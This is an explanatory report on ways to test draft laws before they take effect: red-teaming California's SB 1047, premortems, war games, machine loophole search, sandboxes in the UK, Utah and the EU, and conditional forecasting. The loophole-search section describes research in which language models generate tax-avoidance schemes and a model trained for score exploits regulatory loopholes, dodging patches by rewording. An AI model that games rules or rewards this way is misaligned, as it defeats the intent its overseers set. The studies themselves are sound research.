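Chilson's second official wants to stop AI development. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to certify a model's safety to the state before training it, and an official could have claimed that training must wait until the state accepted the certificate. The final text required developers only to "transmit" their protocol. The official could still open an investigation into the protocol, demand more information, and perhaps ask a court to halt development in the meantime. The official could also issue guidance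 saying that reasonable care rules out releasing a model openly.

Chilson attacks the draft but does not propose new wording. One fix for the first scenario might be to state that financial damage below $500 million is never of comparable severity by itself. A second round of red-teaming would then focus on how to count the damage, because $400 million in immediate losses could pass $500 million once someone adds cancelled flights and lost sales.

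By the time he wrote, legislators had already removed much of what critics had attacked:

- a new Frontier Model Division, although many of its powers moved to a board in another agency
- the division's power to invent requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model
- a "similar performance" test that could have brought in much smaller developers
- possible criminal penalties
- fees on developers

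Chilson adds that many of these changes addressed concerns the bill's supporters had called unjustified or fanciful. This is some evidence that hostile reading improves a draft, though sponsors also drop clauses just to win votes.

Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, so a developer that behaved reasonably had nothing to fear. Chilson accepts that the bill did not impose strict liability (liability without fault), but doubts that this would help a developer much after a disaster. The supporters' reply is stronger than he allows, because courts routinely apply "reasonable care" to doctors and manufacturers, and a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. The reply is weaker against his point about settlements, since a careful developer might still pay to avoid a trial.

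Other opponents overstated what the bill demanded. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* says the bill required developers to "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms, but the text Chilson quotes has no such requirement. The Chamber's complaint that the bill was "a moving target" is fairer, and red teams also have to work with a text that keeps changing.

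The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in Lawfare, called the bill an important first step, as did the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). Chilson saw no evidence of any special risk from models above the bill's threshold. A later California Assembly document quotes the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Red-teaming cannot resolve this dilemma because it looks for ways a rule could go wrong and does not consider the harm that might occur without the rule.

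Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His concerns included fragmented regulation and the need for federal coordination, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), so the veto does not show that he agreed with Chilson's scenarios. It also left Chilson's predictions untested, including a delay of three to six months for new models above the threshold and compliance costs of tens of millions of dollars. California and New York later passed laws with different texts, so those laws cannot show whether his predictions about this bill were right.

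Chilson had openly opposed SB 1047 from the start, and his views may have influenced his choice of roles. Besides the two officials, he mentions a disgruntled employee, a rival company, a criminal who blames the developer, and an accommodating auditor, but he does not work through any of them. He leaves out a developer trying to escape the bill, although avoidance is among the most common side effects of technology rules and a supporter of the bill would probably have started with that role.

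### Premortems and war games

A premortem is a simpler exercise that needs no one to play an adversary. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). The leader tells a team that its plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They read the reasons out one at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

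Legislators could red-team a bill by inviting the people who will have to administer it to point out problems. Before New York passed its law on hiring software, for example, someone from the enforcement agency could have pointed out that the agency had no AI specialists.

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins's account of the experiment in *The premortem* is more modest. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. If Collins is right, the 30% is an increase only in the number of reasons, and the extra ones may be false alarms.

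Later experiments come closer to measuring quality. In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) gave 64 professional planners business scenarios, some of them written as if the events had already happened. With those scenarios, the planners produced more ideas and higher-rated plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings cover only what was on paper.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is the most relevant to accuracy. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so an expert panel could compare the teams' lists with the surprises that had occurred. Teams that held a premortem found more of these surprises than teams that brainstormed, and more risks that the panel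 considered both creative and plausible. The result is encouraging, but it concerns an engineering problem. People change their behaviour in response to a law, and a list of reasons it might fail, written in advance, does not show how they will react to each other.

Policy war games are meant to show how parties might respond to a law and then to each other. Someone reading the bill alone could easily overlook the later responses. In a game, teams play firms, agencies and foreign governments and take turns over several rounds, while an umpire tells them the results of their moves. In a game about SB 1047, the attorney general's team might open an investigation, the developer's team might withdraw its model from California, and a rival's team might then move into the market it left.

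Some evidence suggests that acting out a dispute helps people predict its outcome. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared predictions of the decisions made in six real conflicts. People who played the parties' roles were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37%, and people relying on unaided judgement 28%. These results may not carry over to a new law, which can affect thousands of firms that might respond in ways no one has listed in advance. Green's conflicts involved a few identifiable parties, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions.

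Software can play such games far more often than people can. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), computer-controlled plaintiffs and defendants choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents or offering to settle, under simplified court rules. They found sequences of permitted moves that raised the other side's costs. However, the paper's measure of exploitation flagged about 96% or more of the games for every type of player, including one that followed a simple hand-written strategy, so it is little help in deciding which procedural rule to change.

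### Searching for loopholes by machine

Researchers have taken automated search furthest in tax law, where success is easy to measure in money. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes Shelter Check, a system proposed by three researchers that would let tax authorities, legislatures and courts find avoidance schemes before accountants do. The two main ways to build such a system are to translate the law into code and search the code, and to give the legal text directly to a language model.

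Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) took the first route in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*. They hand-coded a small selection of corporate and tax rules from several countries. A program then tried thousands of ways for an American technology company to set up subsidiaries, license its patent to them and file tax returns. Every complete plan earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so after-tax profits should have been nearly equal. When the plans were ranked by profit, sharp jumps between them pointed to loopholes.

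A second program looked for what the most profitable plans had in common. It found a pattern in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020. The match confirms that the method works on a known case. It is less clear whether the method would find an unknown scheme, because Fratrič and colleagues chose which laws to encode with this one in mind.

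They said the main bottleneck was translating law into code, because the language models they tried did it badly. That obstacle is shrinking. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models write a separate piece of code for each box on American tax forms, run it on tax returns with known answers, and rewrite any piece that gave a wrong result. With OpenAI's GPT-6, the finished code got all 51 new test returns right, while the same model working without code got at most 66% right. But tax forms are much more explicit than statutes, and a draft law has no existing cases with known answers. Its drafters would have to invent test cases and agree on the answers, and doing so might expose some ambiguities.

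Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), who invented Shelter Check, took the second route. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, they collected 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. For each one, they gave two language models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

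One of the o1-preview schemes seems to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and tax authority documents and found no earlier description of it. A taxpayer joins a fund that holds two opposite bets, so one must lose as much as the other wins. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in more money, and the fund sells the winning bet once most of the gain belongs to them.

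The models were much less reliable at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme plainly did not work, then asked the models whether it was at least "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable legal basis. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes and Claude 4 accepted 20. A search that relied on such a model to check its own output would give a drafting office too many false alarms, so the expert's grading is important. It is also the expensive part, because experts often charge more than $1,000 an hour.

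Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) covered many more kinds of rule in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations on matters such as share trading, drug patents and air fares. From those 32 they removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to score as highly as possible under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies exploited the loopholes that 61% of the removed amendments had closed. In the air fare system, a single plan involved nine of the ten loopholes, including booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

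A second model decided whether a strategy matched an amendment, and it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. About 91% of the strategies matched a real amendment. The rate of false alarms on sound rules is unknown, because every rule in the test had a known or planted hole. The model may also have read about the historical loopholes during its original training, since Liu and colleagues found them in news reports, forums and policy documents. Sampling many answers from the model without further training already recovered 54% of the loopholes.

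Patching the loopholes found in a draft may not stop new ones from appearing. In the same experiment, the system wrote a patch for every loophole it had found after each round and added the patches to the rules. The researchers ran five cases for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches blocked the wording of a strategy but left its mechanism intact, so the next strategy reached the same result in more compliant language.

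A language model can also read a law and list its weak points. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), researchers told the Llama 3.3 model to list every ambiguity in 20 Greek laws and sort them into four types, such as vague terms and contradictory clauses. It listed 312, or nearly 16 per law. Repeated runs on five of the laws gave similar proportions of each type, but a lawyer might still find most of the 312 harmless. Legislators often leave a term vague on purpose so that an agency or a court can define it later.

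All these systems worked on existing, reconstructed or invented rules, and none was tested on a bill that a legislature was still debating. A fair test would be to run a search before the vote, seal the results, and compare them a few years later with what firms did.

### Sorting the findings

Red-teaming shows what a draft law permits, which can be very different from what will happen. A detailed story makes its outcome feel likely, even though every added detail is another thing that has to come true. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an outage like Chilson's within ten years, a 20% chance that a large AI model contributed to it, a 50% chance that a prosecutor would try the "comparable severity" argument, and a 50% chance that the developer would then settle or lose. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1.5%. A risk that small would still justify an easy fix to the wording, but it would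 be a poor reason to reject a bill.

Other problems that a red team finds depend on far fewer coincidences. For example, a firm might train a model slightly below a threshold to save money. This requires no disaster or ambitious official, and firms have often done similar things under other rules. A red team can therefore make its list more useful by noting who gains from each problem, how much they gain, and how many other people would have to cooperate.

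A hostile critic has reason to leave the list of flaws unsorted, since a bill looks worse with 50 flaws than with three. Supporters may be tempted to dismiss the whole list because of who wrote it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters of AI safety rules to learn from the dispute over SB 1047 when planning later efforts. Supporters could do so by reading opponents' scenarios for possible repairs to a bill, whether or not they accept the opponents' conclusions. A legislature could also ask both sides to look for flaws in the same draft. Critics would probably find more ways for officials to abuse it, and supporters more ways for firms to avoid it.

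Publishing the results can teach people to exploit the loopholes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 tax schemes to the public, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax, and gave the full set to researchers at the US tax authority. Loopholes in a bill are harder to keep secret, since legislators debate amendments in public and an amendment often reveals the loophole it would close. This does little damage unless the amendment fails, in which case the firms that legislators meant to regulate know how to exploit the loophole before the law takes effect.

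## What can sandboxes, pilots and phased rules show before a rule binds everyone?

Impact assessors and red teams work on paper, but governments can also try out products and rules on real firms and customers. They can use sandboxes to test a product, pilots to test the rule itself, or a phased rule, which takes effect in steps, for example by covering large firms before small ones, with a review before each new step.

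Governments use the terms "sandbox" and "pilot" loosely. Utah calls the trials in its sandbox "pilots", and the EU's "DLT pilot regime" is really a sandbox, because firms apply to it for exemptions that let them trade securities on a blockchain. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) lists sandboxes and pilot regulation as separate tools. In Ahern's account, both give rapid feedback and limit the harm if the regulator or the firm fails. A sandbox can show that a product is safe enough to allow, but finding out how people respond to a new duty requires a pilot.

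Some in Congress hoped that shares in small American companies would attract more dealers and analysts if their prices moved in steps of five cents instead of one. In a pilot from October 2016 to September 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed the wider steps on the shares of about 1,200 small companies, chosen at random, and left others alone. Many of the affected shares became more expensive to trade, there was little sign of the hoped-for benefits, and the commission let the pilot end. No company had volunteered, so the differences between the groups were probably due to the rule.

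### The British sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the world's first regulatory sandbox in 2015, for new financial products such as interest-free advances on salaries. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe four steps:

1. *Application.* Firms of any size apply for one of two six-month rounds a year.
2. *Selection.* The FCA looks for a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, a developed test plan, safeguards for customers, and a need for its help. In the first five rounds it accepted 118 of 375 applicants.
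3. *Testing.* A case officer helps the firm design the test and get authorised. The firm then sells to a limited number of customers and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. *Exit.* After six months the firm submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation.

Cornelli and colleagues studied whether the sandbox helped start-ups raise money, following 56 participating firms from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the firms entered in five rounds, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. After entry, a firm raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, over the next two years. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The researchers also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered and again found a 15% increase. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox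 firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others.

The FCA picked these firms for their promise, so some might have done well anyway. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random. The FCA does not publish the names of firms it turns down, so researchers cannot make the most useful comparison, between firms that narrowly got in and firms that narrowly missed.

Firms were already raising more money in the first three months after entering the sandbox, when the test was at most half finished, so investors cannot have been responding only to its results. Cornelli and colleagues think that supervision reassured investors and that the case officers' advice saved firms money. They also allow that investors may have seen admission as a stamp of approval.

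The study measures benefits to firms, not the side effects of any rule, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess effects on consumers or competition. Firms' capital, survival rates and patents could all rise while customers lost money on the products. To learn whether the sandbox improves regulation, researchers would need a list of the rules the FCA changed because of what it saw there, and evidence of how those changes turned out.

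### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah uses its sandbox more directly to decide whether a rule should change. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. The agency that regulates the company's field must agree. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the main purpose as gathering evidence on whether a rule needs updating and how.

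On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which software prescribes acne treatments, normally a job for a licensed clinician. Patients pay $4.99 a month, send photographs of their face and answer questions about their medical history. Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the software then calculates an "acne severity score". It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

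*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's own description differs in requiring two physicians to approve each early prescription and in mentioning monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the last stage. The state also lets the company leave the first stage only if its software has agreed with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and never missed a condition that should have made it stop.

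A 95% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to publish both figures, a sensible practice that other sandboxes could copy.

A few hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If prescribing software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of the first 500 patients would be harmed is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If the software then treated 100,000 people, it would harm about 100. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor mentions more than 10,000 cases tested before launch. Those tests could catch misread photographs, but they are less likely to show what patients do with the medicine at home.

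An older trial in Utah shows how slowly evidence can arrive. Software from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions there since January 2026. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents. It also listed no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November.

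The trial has nevertheless led to corrections. Doctronic was originally going to qualify for lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total. The office changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, so that a good record on one group could not carry over to another. It also removed two drugs from the list. In early data that the State of Utah presented to its medical board, clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

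In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter about the trial, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the trial, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* explains. The board argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The trial continued, but it cannot yet show whether the board was right about autonomous renewals because none have taken place.

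The state is already drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a proposal that the office published on November 24, 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. The proposal would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. Checking outputs afterwards or checking only a sample, as in Nolla's later stages, would not meet this requirement. Systems without this advance review could operate only inside the sandbox.

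The Utah Office of AI Policy has said it wants 12 months of data before permanent changes to state law. When it published this draft, Nolla's trial was seven weeks old and Doctronic's had apparently produced no data on unsupervised renewals. The draft is cautious, and the office has invited comments, so publishing it early may do little harm. But the text and the office's current time limits show one problem. A sandbox agreement can last three years at most, so a system that worked well without prior review would then have to add that review or close, unless the legislature changed the law again.

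### The sandboxes of the AI Act

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A developer agrees a plan with the national authority, then trains or tests its system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority explains what the Act requires and writes an exit report, which the developer can use to help show compliance. Developers remain liable for harm to others, but authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

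The Act also requires authorities to report every year on their sandboxes, covering any incidents, lessons learned and, where relevant, suggestions for revising the Act. These reports are the main way legislators could learn of a side effect found in a sandbox.

Under the original timetable, the sandboxes had to be running by August 2, 2026, the day the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. A state that used all its time would have learned nothing from its sandbox before those duties applied. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect six days before the deadline gave states until August 2, 2027, to open their sandboxes. It also postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will now have four months before those duties begin, but a single test in the British sandbox takes six months.

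The amendment also creates an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. Small firms get priority access, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this now extends to companies with up to 749 employees. Priority access could make the sandboxes more informative, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

Spain started early, selecting 12 high-risk systems for a trial sandbox in 2025. That December, its AI supervisory agency published compliance guides that drew on the work and covered matters such as risk management and record-keeping. The guides should make the duties easier to meet, and writing them probably exposed some unclear passages in the EU AI Act. But they do not include an estimate of how many firms will abandon a product or redesign it to avoid the high-risk category, and 12 developers who chose to take part would be a poor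 basis for one.

### What small trials miss

Firms volunteer for a sandbox because they expect to gain from it. In the invented example of a yearly reporting duty, 600 of 10,000 firms withdrew their product. A trial with 50 volunteers would probably find no withdrawals, because a firm that is about to give up a product has no reason to join. If the government instead picked 50 firms at random and made them comply, it could expect three to withdraw, with only a 4.5% chance that none would. Requiring firms to take part therefore matters more here than the size of the trial.

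Firms also behave better when someone is watching. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) holds Nolla to a detailed safety protocol, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. The company hopes to expand to younger patients and other conditions, and a bad result would threaten those plans. A later competitor, operating under a general permission with occasional inspections, would have less reason to be careful. Regulators can reduce this problem by making unannounced checks or by continuing to collect data after close supervision ends.

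The hardest effects to detect are those that appear only when everyone has to comply. Suppose a rule requires websites to show first-time visitors a privacy notice that takes 60 seconds to read and three seconds to dismiss. In a trial on one website, half the visitors read it. Once the rule applies everywhere, the average person, who visits 1,000 new websites a year, would need nearly 17 hours to read every notice, so people start reading only one in 100.

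| Per person per year | Trial on one website | Trial result multiplied by 1,000 | Rule on all websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices shown | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notices read | 0.5 | 500 | 10 |
| Total time spent | 32 seconds | 8 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time spent per notice read | 1 minute | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

Nobody in the trial would complain about losing half a minute. An analyst who multiplied the result by 1,000 would overestimate the time people lose, and overestimate the number of notices they read by much more. Across 100 million people, the real rule would take about 100 million hours a year, mostly spent dismissing notices. Experiments on consent notices often have this limitation because they take place on a single site.

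A better trial would select people instead of websites. Researchers could use a browser extension to show the notice to a few hundred volunteers on every new site they visited for several months, and see how quickly the volunteers stopped reading it. Even this would not show how websites would respond, for example by redesigning the notice so that more visitors agree.

The British funding study has a similar difficulty, because Cornelli and colleagues had to assume that the money one firm raised did not affect what another raised. This is plausible for a few dozen small firms, since investors put about £3.8 billion of venture capital into British companies in 2016. If every start-up went through the sandbox, they would all compete for the same money, and admission would no longer distinguish one from another. Effects on outsiders can also be good. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on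 the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that the British sandbox benefited more than the firms that took part.

Nolla's trial could miss a more serious effect of this kind. Its software can prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic, and heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria. Cheap prescriptions for millions of people might measurably increase resistance, but a trial with a few hundred patients is too small to do so in Utah, however carefully physicians review the prescriptions. Doctors already know about antibiotic resistance, so this effect is foreseeable, but the state would have to look for it in research on antibiotic use rather than in the trial's results.

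### Correcting a rule after it starts

Legislators can also include ways to correct problems they failed to foresee. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires an evaluation by a set date, but the rule stays in force unchanged unless someone acts on the findings. An adjustable threshold lets an agency change a number in the rule without a new law.

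Sunset clauses force legislators to decide whether to keep a rule, but they often keep it. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. One of those two had served as the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and early renewals left that practice in place. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was about to expire again. The deadline gave critics a chance to insist on changes, but they also needed the information Edward Snowden had leaked in 2013.

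The Utah law that created the state's AI office also has a sunset clause. It was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027.

Reviews of existing rules happen fairly often, at least in the United States, but those required by law seem to change less. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how nine agencies reviewed their rules. Reviews required by law most often ended with no change, while reviews the agencies chose to do led to changes more often. This does not prove that mandatory reviews are useless, because agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect of causing trouble, whereas a fixed timetable also covers rules that work well.

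The AI Act combines phases with review clauses. Its bans began to apply in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August, with the high-risk duties to follow. As adopted, the Act required the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but set the first full evaluation for 2029, after most of the duties were due to apply. The first major correction, the 2026 amendment, came before that evaluation. Companies and member states had complained that the necessary technical standards were not ready. The phases were still useful, because legislators could postpone duties that had not yet begun without changing those already in force.

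Adjustable thresholds make some corrections faster. The AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of training compute above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Without such a power, a correction can take years. In 2010 the US Congress passed a law that subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision. Critics soon argued that the threshold was too low, but Congress did not raise it until 2018, when it chose $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to some banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision had contributed. Changing a threshold can therefore have unintended consequences of its own, so an agency that can do it quickly needs to assess the new number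 with the same care that the original required.

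## Can forecasters and simulations predict what a rule will do?

To run a pilot, a government has to be willing to impose a rule on some people and wait for the results. Forecasts and simulations cost much less, and analysts can redo them every time a bill changes. They also produce numbers, which makes it easier to check afterwards who was right.

### Scoring a conditional forecast

Suppose two forecasters make conditional forecasts about the invented duty to file a yearly safety report. Each estimates the chance that at least 500 firms will withdraw their product within two years if the duty takes effect, and the chance if it does not.

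| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with the rule | 60% | 60% |
| Chance without the rule | 10% | 55% |
| Predicted effect of the rule | +50 points | +5 points |

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.33 by exaggerating to 90%.

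Suppose the government adopts the rule and 600 firms withdraw. Both forecasters score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, although A thinks the rule made the withdrawals far more likely and B thinks it made them only slightly more likely. Their forecasts for a world without the rule, 10% from A and 55% from B, can't be scored because nobody can observe how many firms would have withdrawn in that world. Scoring them on 100 rules would help a little, since governments would reject some of the rules and the forecasts "without the rule" could then be scored. But each rule would still supply only one of the two outcomes, and governments do not choose at random which rules to adopt.

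### Betting on a bill

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes "futarchy", a form of government in which elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and betting markets would determine which bills become law. For each bill, traders would bet on future welfare in two markets. Bets in one market would count only if the bill passed, and bets in the other only if it failed. The organisers would refund the rest. The bill would become law if traders expected higher welfare with it than without it. A government could also run such markets just for advice.

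The blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that prices like these show which things tend to occur together, not what causes what. Its example is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price, one if the company fires Elon Musk and one if it keeps him. If traders believe the board would fire him only in a crisis, they will expect a low share price after a firing, even if firing him would help.

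Laws have the same problem, because legislators often act when they have reason to worry. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Legislators have seen confidential incident reports that traders have not, so they are more likely to regulate the technology if it is dangerous.

| | Dangerous technology | Fairly safe technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that legislators adopt the rule | 80% | 20% |
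| Chance of a serious accident with the rule | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a serious accident without it | 40% | 10% |

The rule makes accidents less likely whether or not the technology is dangerous. But if legislators adopt it, traders can infer an 80% chance that the technology is dangerous, so they put the chance of an accident at 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If legislators reject it, traders can infer only a 20% chance of danger, so they put the chance of an accident at 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Anyone who took the difference between the two prices as the effect of the rule would wrongly conclude that it causes accidents.

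One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for each set of circumstances, here one pair for a dangerous technology and another for a safe one. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. This remedy can only correct for circumstances that somebody has thought of.

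Another remedy is to let a lottery make the decision in a small share of cases, pay out bets only in those, and refund the rest. The lottery's choice doesn't depend on the danger, so it gives traders no information about it. However, if only one decision in 100 goes to the lottery, traders get their money back 99% of the time and have little reason to do research unless the stakes are very large. Parliaments are unlikely to pass laws this way. An agency could more easily choose firms at random for a trial, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did when it tested five-cent price steps, and ask forecasters to predict the result.

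Legislators could also publish everything they know and keep the market open until they vote. If they have no private information, traders learn nothing new about the technology from the vote. In the example, legislators would have to release the incident reports, which firms may have supplied in confidence.

### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change in a computer simulation, because they can go back and run it again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test 24 language models. The researchers ran a simulated world up to a certain point, gave the models a written report on its state, and asked what would happen next. They then continued the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred gave its true probability, *q*, so they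 could score a forecast probability, *f*, by (*f* − *q*)², which removes luck from the score. They could also change one thing, such as adding a vaccination campaign, and run the world again.

Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the future in Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction about nine times in ten, but often by too much or too little, and on average the revisions did not improve accuracy. None of the models did as well as a simple average taken from other games. The June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which imposing a new form of government on a civilisation made an older Claude model's forecasts much worse, while a meaningless condition left them about the same.

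The models did better with a simulated epidemic. All 23 that answered every question about vaccination beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to be more accurate. However, the report on the simulation explained how the disease spread, and no one can similarly explain how firms affected by a new law will behave.

In the third simulation, of a growing city, Lee and colleagues asked about rare events with an average probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. This result is more relevant to side effects, because most conceivable side effects of a rule are also individually unlikely. A forecaster that overestimated them in the same way would raise many false alarms. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

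AI now forecasts ordinary questions about real events about as well as the best people do. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin well within chance. Conditional questions, the kind a legislator needs answered when choosing between two versions of a bill, are harder for AI. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on these questions, and experts he spoke to in November 2026 still ranked AI behind top human forecasters on them.

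### Experts and policy trials

In a randomised trial, one group receives a policy and a similar group does not, so researchers can measure the policy's effect and compare it with what experts predicted. They have done this mainly for nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, which try to change behaviour without bans or significant financial incentives.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 run by two American government "nudge units". The average nudge in the journals raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting a vaccine, by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. The academic trials were much smaller, so their results varied more by chance, and researchers seldom published the disappointing ones. In the 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos attributed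 the whole gap to this selective publication. In the 2022 journal version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to it and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

An official who used the published average to forecast the results of a government programme would have expected about six times the real effect. Experts also overestimated the effect, but by less, with a median forecast of 4 points for the nudge units. People who worked on nudges professionally came much closer, at 1.95 points.

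The economist and psychologist Katherine Milkman and her colleagues ran another large test, published in 2021, with about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. It was a megastudy, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time on one large sample, with the same measure of success. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compares the results of this and other experiments with professionals' predictions.

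| Experiment | Who made the forecasts | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 programmes to encourage exercise | 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | One extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 text messages about flu vaccines | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 more per 100 people |
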